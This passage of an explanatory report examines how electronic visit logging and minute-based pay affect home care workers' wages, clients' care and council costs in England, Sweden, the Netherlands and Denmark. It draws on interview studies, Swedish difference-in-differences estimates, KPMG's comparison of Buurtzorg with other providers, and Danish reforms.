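Under the tribunal's approach, the agency owes her at least £58.00 for the day, £15.75 more than it paid her. The law averages pay over a pay period of up to a month, so one such day is not a breach, but a month of them would be. The agency could comply without listing travel on payslips if it paid about £17.85 per contact hour.

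The contact rate needed to reach the minimum wage depends on visit length as much as distance. If every visit involves fifteen minutes of travel, the rate is £15.26 for hour-long visits, £18.32 for half-hour visits and £24.42 for quarter-hour visits. Short visits were common when the monitoring spread. A 2016 survey by the trade union UNISON found that 74% of councils used fifteen-minute visits.

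The rota also leaves no time for problems. If the second client has an accident and the worker stays an extra twenty minutes to clean up, she reaches the third client at 9:05 and has to leave at 9:15 to keep to the rota. The third client then gets a third of the care the council ordered. The worker still spends 195 minutes in clients' homes, but she is not paid for the extra twenty minutes and is paid for only ten minutes of the third visit, so her pay falls by £4.33.

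### The workers' accounts

In *Care in a Time of Austerity*, Hayes and Moore (2016) report the workers' side of the same project. In summer 2014 they interviewed 14 women in one city. Nine each worked for a different agency, and five had recently left agencies to work directly for clients. The women tended to count all their time in uniform as their working day, and about half of that time was paid.

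Rita, who was on a zero-hours contract, often arrived late but still had to leave on time, so she could be paid for only fifteen minutes of a half-hour visit. Her busiest days could be her worst paid, because she could lose paid minutes at each visit. She might have to wait for a colleague before using a hoist, or for a client's relative to finish a phone call before she could log in. She also had to explain, "about ten times", that the login call would not appear on the client's bill. Sometimes she forgot to log in. One of her colleagues estimated that monitoring had cost her £50 a week.

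Several women described staying past the scheduled end of visits without pay. Tessa often stayed up to an hour extra when a client was ill or had fallen. Her managers told her that the agency would not pay her for this time because the council would not pay the agency. Anne, who had since left her agency, once found a client stuck on a broken stairlift, with the client's disabled husband stranded upstairs. She stayed for several hours without pay until the engineers came, and felt she had no choice.

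Nobody ordered Anne to leave, so in one sense she kept her autonomy, but she paid for it herself, and the system relied on her doing so. Hayes and Moore found the same pattern on ordinary days. When time ran out, Donna skipped the washing-up or the bins, and often went back later, unpaid, to do them. Others could not or would not go back, and were embarrassed by the work they left undone. Rita spent hours sorting things out after a hurried colleague gave a client the wrong medicine, and she lost pay because the agency gave the rest of her day's visits to somebody else.

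### Staying to fill the slot

Workers were underpaid when visits overran, and the log also gave them a reason to stay when clients did not need them. One worker interviewed for the project had a client who sometimes wanted only a cup of tea and some toast, which took fifteen minutes of a thirty-minute visit. If she left then, she would be paid for only fifteen minutes, so she stayed until the half hour was nearly up, and the council's log would show a complete visit.

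Hayes (2018), in *Work-time technology and unpaid labour in paid care work*, draws on research with 30 home care workers in a southern English city between 2012 and 2014, and focuses on one of them, whom she calls Debbie. When a client turned down a bath or was absorbed in a television programme, Debbie's manager still expected her to stay for the full half hour, so she sat in a corner of the room. Another client insisted on all of his 45 minutes and threatened to report anyone who left early. This was reasonable, since he was paying for the time, but Debbie complained that she could not give his spare minutes to someone who needed them.

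The rounding rules created a stronger incentive for thresholding, which means supplying just enough of a measured service to reach the next payment level. Debbie's agency paid for a half-hour visit in full if she stayed at least 23 minutes, but for only 15 minutes if she stayed 22. The minimums for full pay were 38 minutes for a 45-minute visit and 53 for an hour. In a half-hour visit, the 23rd minute therefore doubled her pay, and the remaining seven added nothing.

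Authority B responded by paying by the exact minute. That removes the jump at 23 minutes and saves the council from paying for seven minutes that nobody worked. Workers still have some reason to stay longer, because at £13 an hour another minute with the client earns about 22p, while a minute in the car earns nothing. Moore and Hayes are therefore only partly right to argue that exact billing removes that reason. It clearly does remove the paid travel time that some workers had in practice. A worker who stayed 23 minutes, received 30 minutes' pay and drove for seven was in effect paid for the drive, although no contract mentioned it.

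Finishing early also carried a penalty. Debbie said that if she left a client ten minutes early because she was rushing, managers would shorten that client's slot on the next day's rota. Economists call it a ratchet when an employer uses a good result to set a harder target, so that workers learn to hide good results. Here the client also loses care time, perhaps because of one hurried morning.

### The councils' case

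A client who depends on a care worker for food or insulin can be in danger if nobody comes. Electronic monitoring alerts council officers to a missed visit straight away, while a paper timesheet might reach them weeks later. Authority A also wanted to spare clients the pressure of signing timesheets for care they might not have received. One of its officers used the logs to check complaints that workers had not turned up, and to investigate possible neglect when a client had missed important medication. The log could show only that the worker was in the house, but that could clear her of a false accusation.

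The councils also had good reason to think they were paying for care nobody received. Authority B used to pay for every hour it had commissioned, including visits that clients cancelled on the doorstep, for instance because a daughter had come round. The software supplier's marketing manager told Moore and Hayes that by the end of a day a half-hour visit often lasted only 18 or 20 minutes, and that delivered time could differ from commissioned time by up to 40%. An agency manager described workers who left after twenty minutes without logging out, then logged in at the next house. As in the American system, officers also distrusted visits that agencies entered by hand.

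Authority A reported saving 10% of its budget for buying adult social care after it began paying only for logged time, and Hampshire reported saving more than £1 million in 2013–14. The software supplier published the Hampshire figure, so it deserves some caution. Councils badly needed the money after an effective 26% cut in their funding between 2010 and 2014.

Hayes argues that these savings came from workers' pay. Some surely did, but nobody has worked out how much came from no longer paying for visits that never happened and how much from no longer paying for minutes that had covered travel between visits. Even some council staff doubted that the system improved care. "All it does is tells you that somebody turned up," a service manager in Authority A said.

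Clients want help at breakfast, lunch and bedtime and need much less in between, so someone has to bear the cost of the quiet hours. One agency manager recalled that councils used to employ care assistants from 8am to 4pm, although the work might run out by noon or 2pm. The council paid for the quiet hours. Contact-time contracts moved that cost to the agencies, which used zero-hours contracts to pass it on to workers. Debbie could make little use of the gaps between her visits. Her two-year-old son cried when he saw her in uniform, so she stayed away from home until her shift was over.

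### Is the clock to blame, or the price?

Like the American interviews, these 14 interviews cannot show how common the experiences were. Nobody compared payslips from before and after monitoring began or measured what happened to clients. The three publications on the two councils draw on the same interviews, so they do not independently confirm one another's findings.

Other research helps to separate the effects of electronic monitoring from those of linking it to pay. Hayes and Moore cite a 2010 survey of care workers whom a council employed directly, and who tried out monitoring while their hours and pay were secure. Their work became more intense, but they did not cut back on the extra things they did for clients. One of them still complained that managers would tell her "that you are not paid to talk", so monitoring seems to do some harm even when pay is secure. The worst effects in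 the south-west, such as the lost wages and unpaid overruns, came from linking monitoring to pay.

In *It's All About Time*, Rubery, Grimshaw and colleagues (2015) built an index of "fragmented time" for 52 independent providers in England. It covered practices such as zero-hours contracts and pay for face-to-face time only, which they found to be widespread. They traced these practices directly to councils that bought care in strict blocks of time. Providers could adjust a rota to suit a valued worker, but often at the expense of her colleagues, and they still struggled to recruit and keep staff.

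Moore and Hayes also looked at seven councils that had adopted UNISON's Ethical Care Charter, which calls for paid travel and a higher wage. Only one of them paid by the exact minute, and one of that council's agencies covered the shortfall so that its workers would not lose pay. The councils that put the charter into practice successfully had spent more money.

### A right that few workers can enforce

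Home care workers' right to pay for travel between visits has been fairly clear for more than a decade, since an appeal tribunal ruled for a worker in a case that UNISON brought. Many workers have still not been paid for it. UNISON (2019) found that 54% of English councils did not require agencies in their contracts to pay for this travel. In 2023 the union reported that 75% of care workers were not paid for it.

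Kennedy describes why so few underpaid care workers recover their unpaid wages. Employment tribunal decisions do not bind later tribunals, so a worker may have to sue the same employer twice. The tax authority, HMRC, enforces the minimum wage but relies heavily on complaints, and only 18% of care workers told UNISON that their payslips showed clearly whether they had received travel pay. A worker on a zero-hours contract also has to consider that an annoyed manager can stop offering her work. In the decade before UNISON's 2023 report, no care provider faced a criminal investigation over the minimum wage.

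Recent surveys suggest that little has changed. *Behind Closed Doors*, a survey of 511 current and former home care workers by the worker-run network Homecare Voices, found that 72% were paid only for contact time. About 70% thought that pay for all working time would do most to keep people in the job. Respondents to a campaigning group's survey are probably not typical, but the figure is close to UNISON's.

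The same group's *Time For Change* (2026) reports that five of 150 English councils actively checked what home care workers earned, although the government expects councils to have evidence that their contractors pay the minimum wage. Hardly any councils know what a worker was paid for a visit, but many can find out to the minute when she left the client's house.

### What councils buy now

Council fees remain low, averaging £24.10 an hour in 2025–26. *'Urgent' call for sustainable homecare funding* (Lepone, 2025) reports this figure from research by the Homecare Association, the agencies' trade body. The association calculated that an agency needed £32.14 an hour to operate safely and legally, and only 1% of contracts met that figure. In England, 27% of contracts did not even cover the direct cost of employing someone at the minimum wage (Homecare Association, 2025). The association's members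 would gain from higher fees, but its calculation has some official standing because government guidance directs councils to its approach. The association puts the minimum for 2026–27 at £34.42, according to Which?'s *Paying for care at home*.

In the invented rota, the council pays about £78 for the day's 3¼ contact hours, at £24.10 an hour. The worker's legal minimum pay is £58, which leaves only £20 for her holiday pay, pension, mileage and training, the employer's national insurance, and office staff. To stay in business, an agency can plan closer rounds, charge private clients more, or underpay her for travel, which is the easiest of the three to hide.

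In July 2026 the government announced a negotiating body for the first Fair Pay Agreement in adult social care. *National Care Service* (Elton, 2026) compares care workers' current pay with the prime minister's promise of fair pay. A higher hourly rate will disappoint care workers if it applies only to contact time. On the invented rota, raising the rate from £13 to £15 would lift the effective hourly wage from £8.89 to £10.26, still well below the minimum wage.

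The second reform deals with travel. In *More familiar carers and less travel under new social care plans* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care said in November that it would encourage councils to divide their areas into neighbourhoods, each with one or two main providers. Guidance is due in the spring. It cites research on six Bristol providers, which estimated that reorganising existing visits by zone could deliver the same care with 35% less staff time and 65% less driving. Clients should also see the same people more often, which is important for relational care.

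These are estimates of what a better map could achieve, and no agency has yet reported results on that scale. Even with such savings, contact-time pay could still fall below the minimum wage. For example, cutting the counted travel on the invented rota by 65% raises the effective wage only to £10.30. The Homecare Association's chief executive, Jane Townson, welcomed the plan but asked for "payment for whole rounds rather than contact minutes" and for fees that cover the cost of care.

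If a council paid for whole rounds, an agency would have less reason to plan them tightly, and the council would bear the cost of the gaps between visits. The council would also need to know that every client had a proper visit. It could use the existing log to check this without basing anyone's pay on it.

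## Time tracking in Swedish home care

Interviews with English and American care workers and clients describe problems that time tracking can cause, but those studies did not compare care before and after it was introduced. *Time tracking in home care* (Jordahl, Blix and colleagues, 2023) attempts this comparison in Sweden using official data, and also reports a survey of municipal managers. Most managers who gave an opinion thought that time tracking had improved quality, and more thought that it had lowered costs than raised them. The estimates from official data, however, suggest that costs rose by about a tenth and that quality stayed the same or fell slightly.

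### How municipalities use the log

Sweden's 290 municipalities provide care for older people and pay for it mainly from local income tax. Each decides whether to track home care workers' time. Where they do, workers log the start and end of each visit with a phone or an electronic tag. Managers use the log to check that clients get the help they are entitled to and to see how staff spend the day. Many municipalities also use it to calculate what they owe private providers.

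Under the rules of Danderyd, a suburb of Stockholm, home care workers log the start and end times of most visits. But a shopping trip without the client counts as 30 minutes, however long it takes (Danderyds kommun, *Registrering av insatser gällande fr.o.m. 2026-03-16*).

*Styrning av hemtjänsten* (Brooks, 2025), a report on the management of home care for Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, describes a trade-off in how municipalities pay. Those that pay for delivered hours avoid paying for care that never took place, but they tend to issue detailed orders and create more paperwork. Paying for the hours a care manager has approved gives workers more freedom, but the provider has no direct financial reason to deliver all of those hours.

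Municipalities also vary widely in how strictly they apply time tracking. Just over half of the 88 municipalities in Brooks's survey set a time for individual activities, mostly from standard tables. In 24%, workers had to follow these times as exactly as possible, and in 15% they could not use the minutes for anything else the client wanted that day. One manager said it was rather sad that clients had also learned to think in minutes. Jordahl and colleagues distinguish only between municipalities with and without time tracking, so their estimates average over strict and relaxed versions.

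### What managers believed

The researchers emailed their survey to all 290 municipalities in November 2020, during the pandemic, and 129 replied. Of these, 94 had introduced digital time tracking. The researchers asked whether following up and analysing time use had changed the quality and cost of home care.

| Managers' view | Quality (58 answers) | Costs (51 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Better, or cheaper | 65% | 43% |
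| No change | 33% | 35% |
| Worse, or dearer | 2% | 22% |

The percentages represent few people. About 38 managers thought quality had improved, nearly all of them only somewhat, and 22 thought costs had fallen. If the analysis caused the gains, managers who did it monthly should have seen larger gains than those who did it yearly. Jordahl and colleagues found no such relationship, but fifty-odd answers are too few to reveal a modest one.

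### Estimating the effect from staggered adoption

Records from before and after tracking cannot show its effect by themselves, because quality and costs change everywhere for other reasons. Researchers therefore compare the change in places that adopted tracking with the change over the same years in places that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a municipality introduces tracking, and the share of its clients who say that staff always treat them well rises from 74% to 77%. In municipalities without tracking, the share rises from 75% to 80% over the same period. The estimated effect is

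(77 − 74) − (80 − 75) = −2 points.

These invented figures show how an honest manager could reach the wrong conclusion. The manager sees that the share rose three points after the new system arrived and credits the system. But the share would probably have risen five points anyway, so the estimated effect is negative.

Swedish municipalities adopted time tracking in different years between 2000 and 2021, with a peak around 2014 to 2017. This helps to separate the effects of tracking from those of national events, such as a new law or an expensive wage settlement, which affect every municipality at once. A municipality that adopted tracking in 2018 can also serve as a comparison for one that adopted it in 2015, until its own tracking starts.

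In symbols, the model is

Y = βD + γz + μ + λ + ε,

where Y is an outcome, such as cost, in one municipality in one year. D is 0 up to and including the year of adoption and 1 afterwards. The researchers started the effect a year late because they did not know the month of adoption, and because a municipality needs time to act on the new information. The term μ captures lasting differences between municipalities, such as long driving distances, and λ captures whatever affected all of them that year. The controls in z are population density, the share of people over 65, the share with a foreign background and the share in work. The remaining variation is ε, and β is the effect of tracking.

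The ordinary way of fitting this equation can mislead because it also compares late adopters with early ones. If tracking raises costs a little more each year, an early adopter's costs are still rising when a late adopter starts tracking, so the late adopter's increase looks too small. Jordahl and colleagues used Callaway and Sant'Anna's newer method, which compares adopters only with municipalities that do not yet have tracking.

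### What the estimates show

The comparison covers 69 municipalities that reported the year they adopted time tracking and 27 that had not adopted it by the end of the period. The ranges below extend about two standard errors on either side of each estimate.

| Outcome | Average across municipalities | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different workers one client sees in two weeks | 14.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 to +1.1 |
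| Clients who say that staff treat them well | 77% | −2.0 points | −4.3 to +0.3 |
| Clients who say that staff have enough time | 84% | −1.0 point | −3.4 to +1.5 |
| Cost per client | 287,000 kronor | +12.5% | +4% to +22% |

The cost estimate is the most certain. The researchers round the increase to about 10%, but their coefficient of 0.118 is in logarithms, so the increase is actually 12.5%, or about 36,000 kronor per client. Phones and software alone could hardly cost that much.

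The evidence on quality is much weaker. The fall in the share of clients who feel well treated is significant only at the 10% level. If the three quality measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 27% of the time. Staff continuity, the number of different workers a client sees, matters a great deal for relational care but did not change. Clients see an average of more than 14 workers in a fortnight, so continuity could improve a lot.

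### What could be wrong

Cost per client mixes two things:

cost per client = cost per hour × hours per client.

The estimated 12.5% increase in cost per client could mean that clients received more hours of care or that each hour cost more. Suppose a client is approved for 30 hours of help a month but receives 24. If time tracking reveals the shortfall and the provider starts to deliver 27, cost per client rises by 12.5%, although an hour of care costs the same as before and the client is better off. If the cost of an hour rose instead, the municipality would be paying more for the same care. Jordahl and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which happened. More hours should probably have led more clients to say that staff had enough time. The estimated change in that share is slightly negative, but its range is wide enough to include a small gain.

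Municipalities also chose when to adopt time tracking. One with rapidly rising costs has a good reason to adopt it, and its costs might have kept rising faster than elsewhere even without tracking. The usual check is to compare trends in adopting and non-adopting municipalities before adoption, but the paper does not report this comparison. Since 2009, Swedish law has let municipalities open home care to private providers and let clients choose among them. Some municipalities may have introduced tracking at the same time to pay the new providers, in which case the estimate would combine the effects of both changes.

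The sample is also small. The cost data start in 2014, so municipalities that adopted earlier have no pre-adoption costs to compare. The cost estimate uses 434 yearly observations, equivalent to 62 municipalities with complete data. Subtracting the 27 non-adopters would leave only about 35 adopters. Of the 94 adopters, 25 gave no usable adoption year, and some of the rest were reporting events from long ago, so their dates may be wrong. Wrong dates mix up the years before and after adoption, which usually pulls an estimate towards zero. They are therefore unlikely to explain the rise in costs, but they could hide a change in quality.

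The researchers had no data on clients' health, such as falls or hospital admissions. They also report nothing about workers. IFN, the research institute where Jordahl and Persson worked, does list working conditions on the project's page, *Welfare technologies and governance*, among the effects that could be identified because municipalities adopted tracking at different times. Stockholm University researchers found that 72% of home care staff had seriously considered quitting in 2025. Comparing municipalities by when they adopted tracking could show whether it contributed to this.

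In May 2026 Ratio, Blix's research institute, still listed Jordahl and colleagues' study as a working paper, and nobody seems to have published a replication. In the closest later work, *Välfärdsteknik i äldreomsorgen*, Ellegård and Persson (2026) examined other technology, including night cameras, motion alarms, GPS alarms and daytime video support, in Swedish municipalities from 2016 to 2023. They found no clear link between the technology and savings. Municipalities that used more of it recorded more falls, possibly because alarms detected falls that nobody would otherwise have noticed. A new system for logging visits could likewise make home care appear worse on some measures because it records more.

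### Could the managers be right?

Jordahl and colleagues suggest that managers may be out of touch with daily work, or inclined to think well of a system they introduced. Brooks's survey makes the first explanation plausible. In that survey, 13% of the managers who commission care thought that staff had little say over how long an activity took, compared with 32% of the managers who run the units. Most respondents to the 2020 survey were responsible for home care across a whole municipality, so they were probably closer to the managers who commission care.

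The researchers also consider whether the managers were right and the estimates missed the improvement. They think this is unlikely because a general improvement should have appeared in at least one of their three measures. But the most plausible benefit of a visit log is fewer late or missed visits, which none of the three measures captures directly.

Brooks found that the way managers organised home care explained about 22% of the variation in clients' satisfaction with its availability, which includes whether staff came at the agreed time, but only 2% of the variation in their satisfaction with the staff. The Swedish study relied on questions closer to those about staff. Brooks also calls client satisfaction a blunt measure of quality, partly because some clients lower their demands when they see how busy the staff are.

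### Contact time and satisfied clients

Two of the researchers, Jordahl and Persson, had earlier reported a more hopeful result in *Exploring Digital Time Measurement in the Public Sector* (2018). They used logs from 15 municipalities to calculate the share of working time that home care units spent with clients. Units with a higher share delivered more of the hours that care managers had approved, and their clients were just as satisfied.

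*Digital insyn i omsorgen ställer krav på ledarskapet* (Dagens Samhälle, 2018) explained the measure for a wider public. The average share of working time spent with clients was 58%, or 4 hours 38 minutes of an eight-hour day, and municipalities ranged from 40% to 70%. Raising the average to 70% would give clients nearly an hour more per worker per day, but that hour has to come from driving, planning, meetings and rest. The article warned that a target close to 100% would wear staff out and that a narrow focus on the measured share could damage motivation.

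This finding is compatible with the later one. The 2018 study compared only units that already logged their time. A well-planned round can produce both high contact time and satisfied clients, but starting to measure contact time does not make a round well planned. The two studies also measured satisfaction differently. Jordahl and Persson counted "always" and "often" as equally favourable answers, whereas the 2023 study found that fewer clients said staff always treated them well. A client who moved from "always" to "often" would have counted as a loss only in the later study.

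### Electronic monitoring in other jobs

Research on other workplaces gives some idea of what Swedish home care workers may have experienced. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples in a meta-analysis. Monitored employees were slightly more stressed (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10), but their performance was no different (−0.01). Monitoring accounted for about 1% of the variation in stress. Performance targets may make the effects of monitoring worse.

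Jordahl and colleagues report that another meta-analysis, published by Ravid and colleagues in 2023, also found more stress and no gain in performance. The way employers monitor still seems to matter. A preliminary version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively.

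These results fit the Swedish estimates but apply only loosely to home care. Most of the field studies took place in call centres, where software can track nearly the whole job, and some laboratory studies lasted minutes, including one in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. A home care log records when the worker arrives and leaves, so she keeps more control over the visit itself, but she may still feel hurried by the time allowed.

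### Trials of looser schedules

Some Swedish municipalities are now loosening their schedules. *Hemtjänsten tänkte nytt*, published by the insurer Afa Försäkring, reports that one municipality moved its roughly 600 home care staff to a trust-based way of working during 2024. Sick leave fell by an average of 2% over two years, though it may have fallen in other municipalities too. Costs rose during the pilot and then returned to the earlier budget level. A researcher is still evaluating the change. The temporary rise in costs suggests that part of the increase the 2023 study attributes to tracking may be the cost of reorganising, which any new system would bring.

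Stockholm School of Economics' *Research on the effect of moving away from minute-by-minute schedules* describes experiments in several municipalities, led by Nora Hansson Bittár, that randomly assign home care units to flexible scheduling or their existing schedules. This is a stronger test because a municipality's reasons for changing cannot explain the results. The researchers will follow staff wellbeing and the quality of care over time. The project runs until 2027 and has not yet reported results.

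## Home care with less clock: the Netherlands and Denmark

The Swedish experiments with flexible schedules have no results yet, but the Netherlands and Denmark have been moving away from strictly timed care for longer. Buurtzorg, a Dutch home nursing organisation whose founders rejected care by timed task, grew from one team in 2007 to about 900 in 2022. Danish municipalities then tried parts of its model, and since July 2025 a new Danish law has replaced separately granted services with broad packages of care. Both countries still count time, but the count is less closely tied to individual visits. The evidence on the effects of these changes is weaker than Buurtzorg's reputation suggests.

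### Care products specified to the minute

In the 1980s, Dutch community nurses largely decided for themselves what patients needed. Jos de Blok, who did that job and later co-founded Buurtzorg, remembers having no management structure or planning tools. In the 1990s the government, worried about costs, gave these decisions to outside assessors. According to *Buurtzorg*, a case study by the policy organisation Centre for Public Impact, assessors set out which tasks a patient should get and which grade of worker should do them. Staff could provide only these care "products", in a time specified to the minute. The rate home care companies received depended on how complex the product was.

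The Dutch system divided the work by skill, so a cheaper worker gave the shower and a nurse gave the injection. Companies could raise their margins by delivering more products with cheaper staff, and they neglected prevention, which would have reduced how many products a patient needed. Some patients saw more than 30 different workers.

Weeks could pass between the assessment and the first visit, so nurses often found that a patient's condition had changed, but they could provide only what the assessor had authorised. In a 1999 focus group, one home care worker said she used to agree things with people herself but now just had to "execute", and that "Our profession has just been eroded." Sickness absence reached 10.4%. The system did not control costs either. Long-term care spending rose from 2.8% of Dutch GDP in 1996 to 4% in 2005, though an ageing population would have pushed it up under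 any system.

### How a Buurtzorg team works

De Blok, Gonnie Kronenberg and Ard Leferink founded Buurtzorg, which means "neighbourhood care", as a nonprofit in 2006. *Home Care by Self-Governing Nursing Teams*, a 2015 Commonwealth Fund study by Gray, Sarnak and Burgers, describes teams of 10 to 12 nurses who look after 50 to 60 patients in one neighbourhood. The nurses assess each patient, write the care plan and provide all the care, including the washing and dressing that other providers leave to cheaper staff. They also teach patients to look after themselves and involve family and neighbours, with the aim of no longer being needed.

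Three or four nurses usually share a patient, according to *Buurtzorg* (Bernstein, Sandino and colleagues, 2022), a Harvard Business School case that the organisation approved before publication. Teams have no managers and hire their own colleagues, find their own offices and plan their own rotas. In 2022, 22 coaches each advised 40 to 50 teams, and a team could tell its coach to leave.

Two changes in the rules made this possible. Buurtzorg spent several years negotiating a single hourly price with insurers, so that it is paid the same for an hour of washing as for an hour of wound care. After a pilot in 2010–11, the government exempted Buurtzorg from outside assessment, and it later wound down the assessment agency.

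### The hours Buurtzorg still records

Buurtzorg's nurses register their hours, and insurers pay for the hours of care they deliver, although accounts of the model often give the impression that it abolished timekeeping. At least 62% of a team's hours must go to patient care, because a team below that level loses money. Topholm, Møller and Buch (2025) put the requirement at 61% in their Danish study of the model, *Implementering, innovation eller inkrementel forandring*, and add that Buurtzorg closes unprofitable teams. A nurse on a typical 32-hour week therefore needs to spend just under 20 hours with patients, which leaves about 12 for travel, notes, meetings and training.

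Coaches can see these figures for each team and nurse, and teams can compare themselves with other named teams every month. Buurtzorg's nurses also enter patients' problems, treatments and outcomes in a standard format, and some of this goes to insurers. Buurtzorg probably knows more about its nurses' time than an English council knows about care workers' time.

The main difference is how the record affects a nurse's pay. Buurtzorg pays salaries based on qualifications and years of service, so a nurse earns the same while driving as while changing a dressing. In most years everyone also receives a bonus, typically about half a month's salary, from the organisation's surplus, which one nurse among 10,000 can hardly affect. In the multitask model's terms, the rate α on her own recorded minutes is close to zero, even though her employer's income depends on them. The pressure reaches her through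 her team, which has to stay above the threshold.

The records are not always accurate. Insurers refuse to pay for anything after the day a patient dies, so if the family was too upset to hold the closing meeting that day, a nurse could hold it later and backdate it. Some care plans must be written by a nurse with the highest qualification, so if the nurse who knew the patient best lacked it, she wrote the plan and a better-qualified colleague signed it. These nurses, like the American clients who let a worker leave ten minutes early, had sensible reasons for entries an auditor would call false.

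### KPMG's comparison

Competitors accused Buurtzorg of choosing complex patients, who need more billable hours per visit and so less unpaid travel between visits. The health ministry asked the consulting firm KPMG to compare it with other providers, and KPMG published the results in January 2015, using data from 2013. Gray and colleagues report the main figures:

| Per client, per year | Buurtzorg | Other providers |
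|---|---|---|
| Hours of home care | 108 | 168 |
| Home care cost | €6,428 | €7,995 |
| Later costs, mainly nursing homes | €2,029 | €2,510 |
| Later doctor and hospital costs | €7,787 | €5,187 |
| Total, adjusted for differences between patients | €15,357 | €15,856 |

Buurtzorg's home care cost about €60 an hour, compared with about €48 at other providers, but its clients used 36% fewer hours, so their home care cost 20% less. After adjusting for patients' needs, KPMG found that 62% of providers were more expensive than Buurtzorg. This supports Buurtzorg's claim that it provides home care cheaply without relying on patients who need less care.

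The saving in total costs is much smaller. Buurtzorg's clients cost €2,600 more in doctor and hospital care, which put it among the most expensive tenth of providers for such care. Before adjustment for patient differences, total costs were €16,244 for Buurtzorg and €15,692 for the others, or about €550 higher for Buurtzorg. The adjustment turns that into a saving of about €500, or 3%, so the result depends heavily on how well KPMG adjusted for those differences. KPMG did not say how Buurtzorg's patients differed from those of other providers.

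Gray and colleagues suggest that highly trained nurses may spot more problems that need a doctor, or that doctors may send Buurtzorg more patients whose health is declining. Another possible explanation is that some patients needed more home care than they got. A 2009 study by Ernst & Young found fewer emergency admissions among Buurtzorg's patients, but the organisation was much smaller then.

The organisation is paid by the hour yet uses few hours per patient, probably partly because its nurses are in demand. If a team has more patients than it can take on, it can use an hour saved with one patient to bill for another, so it earns nothing extra by prolonging care. A provider short of patients would have a stronger reason to stay longer.

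### Less timing, or better-trained nurses?

Buurtzorg's patients gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 between 2008 and 2013, and its scores were about 30% above the national average. Staff turnover was 10% a year, compared with 15% elsewhere, and sickness absence was about half the industry average. Joost de Blok, the founder's son and likely successor, said that Buurtzorg's data team wondered whether the patient ratings "say that much".

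Looser timing came with several other changes, any of which might explain these results. About 65% of Buurtzorg's nurses had a bachelor's degree, compared with 10% at conventional providers. A well-trained nurse can notice an infection while helping someone wash, and would probably need fewer visits under any payment system. Small teams also save time, because nobody has to explain the patient's routine to a stranger. Overheads were 8% of costs, compared with 25% elsewhere, which left more money for salaries.

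Selection could also affect the results. Many nurses joined to get away from hierarchical employers, so their satisfaction partly reflects who applied. Teams also choose their colleagues and decide which patients to accept. Gray and colleagues found no evidence of cherry-picking, but relied partly on de Blok's own account of referrals and visit lengths.

All Buurtzorg teams work under the same timing rules, but some spent many more hours than others on the same type of patient. When Buurtzorg brought slow and fast teams together in 2021, it found that they had often done the same things for patients. Staff on the faster teams had different attitudes or more education, or were better at negotiating as a team. This was a management exercise rather than a study, so it only weakly suggests that looser timing rules do not by themselves make care quicker.

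The best-known British test, a London pilot reported in BMJ Open in 2018, is also inconclusive. Patients and family doctors liked the self-managing nursing team, and many patients preferred it to their previous district nursing, particularly for its continuity. Nurses and managers struggled to fit the team into a large health service organisation. The evaluators could not cost the service or compare its results with ordinary district nursing. District nurses in England were already salaried, so the pilot tested self-management much more than it tested ending payment by the minute.

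### Denmark's fixed teams

Danish municipalities are responsible for home care, and until 2025 they allotted it in timed services. An assessor granted each service, such as cleaning or help with a bath, separately. A planner then put the services on a route list, which a care worker followed.

Early Danish enthusiasm for Buurtzorg relied on a simple story in which the nurse first had a cup of coffee with the client and then 40% of the need for care more or less disappeared. VIVE, the Danish Center for Social Science Research, corrects this story in *Buurtzorg-teams forudsætter frihed under ansvar*, which compares Buurtzorg to a franchise company that gives its teams data, training and planning tools.

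From 2021 to 2023 the state gave 25 municipalities 191.6 million kroner, an average of about 7.7 million each, to set up fixed, interdisciplinary and self-managing teams. Topholm and colleagues analysed 50 interviews with 159 project leaders, managers and other key staff. They found that the municipalities had changed the idea more than they had changed themselves:

| Feature of Buurtzorg | What the 25 municipalities did |
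|---|---|
| At most 12 people in a team | 6 kept to about 12, and 11 had teams of more than 20 |
| Nurses and care workers in one team | 13 merged them, and 12 kept them in separate organisations |
| Self-management | 7 aimed for a high degree of it, and 18 dropped it |
| Teams assess clients' needs | 4 tried it |

Managers wanted to keep control of budgets, and several doubted that the law on free choice of provider allowed teams to assess clients. Working-time agreements made it hard for one team to cover day and night. Some staff also resisted. Nurses feared losing contact with other nurses, and care workers worried about quarrels over who would work on Christmas Eve. Many did not want the burden of managing their own rota, especially without the higher pay and training that came with it in the Netherlands.

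VIVE's *Hovedrapport*, the main evaluation, concluded in 2024 that fixed teams could improve care and job satisfaction. Staff thought teams were best with seven to twelve people at work, fewer than most of the municipalities had chosen. KL, DSR and FOA (2024), the municipalities' association and two unions, reported that staff and managers in three municipalities found the work more meaningful and the care better. None of these findings is a measured effect on clients' health or on costs.

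### What clients and relatives noticed

*Borgeres og pårørendes oplevelse af ældrepleje i faste, tværfaglige og selvstyrende teams* (Aarhus and Fischer, 2025) is based on observations of care in 30 homes and interviews with 29 clients and 23 relatives, in three municipalities that were among the furthest ahead with such teams. Clients liked the idea of fixed teams. When they knew the worker, care felt easier and less intrusive, and the worker could notice changes sooner. For many, the visits were an important part of their social life.

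Most clients still saw different workers because of sickness, holidays and the way municipalities arranged cover. Many had little say over their care, which depended on the assessor's decision and the worker's route list. Some relatives had to pass messages between shifts. Publicity about fixed teams had raised expectations, which made the disappointment worse. These municipalities had worked on the teams for years, so a slow start does not fully explain the problem.

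Five of the seven municipalities in a separate scheme let clients swap a planned service for something else, such as coffee or a walk. Kjellberg, Buch and Topholm (2026), in *Evaluering af puljen til forsøg med selvvisitation*, report that most clients were happy with the help they had and did not want to swap. This is some evidence against the idea that clients would trade tasks for company if the rules allowed it. Someone who needs a shower may want both the shower and the conversation, and a swap offers only one. The evidence is indirect, though, because the evaluators interviewed managers, staff and providers rather than clients.

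### From single services to packages

The Danish elderly care act, in force since 1 July 2025, requires municipalities to offer a few broad care packages. Each package covers personal care, practical help and some retraining after illness, and from 2027 it must also include nursing. As the client's needs change, the worker and client can now adjust the help within the package without a new formal decision. The act also calls for as few different workers in the home as possible.

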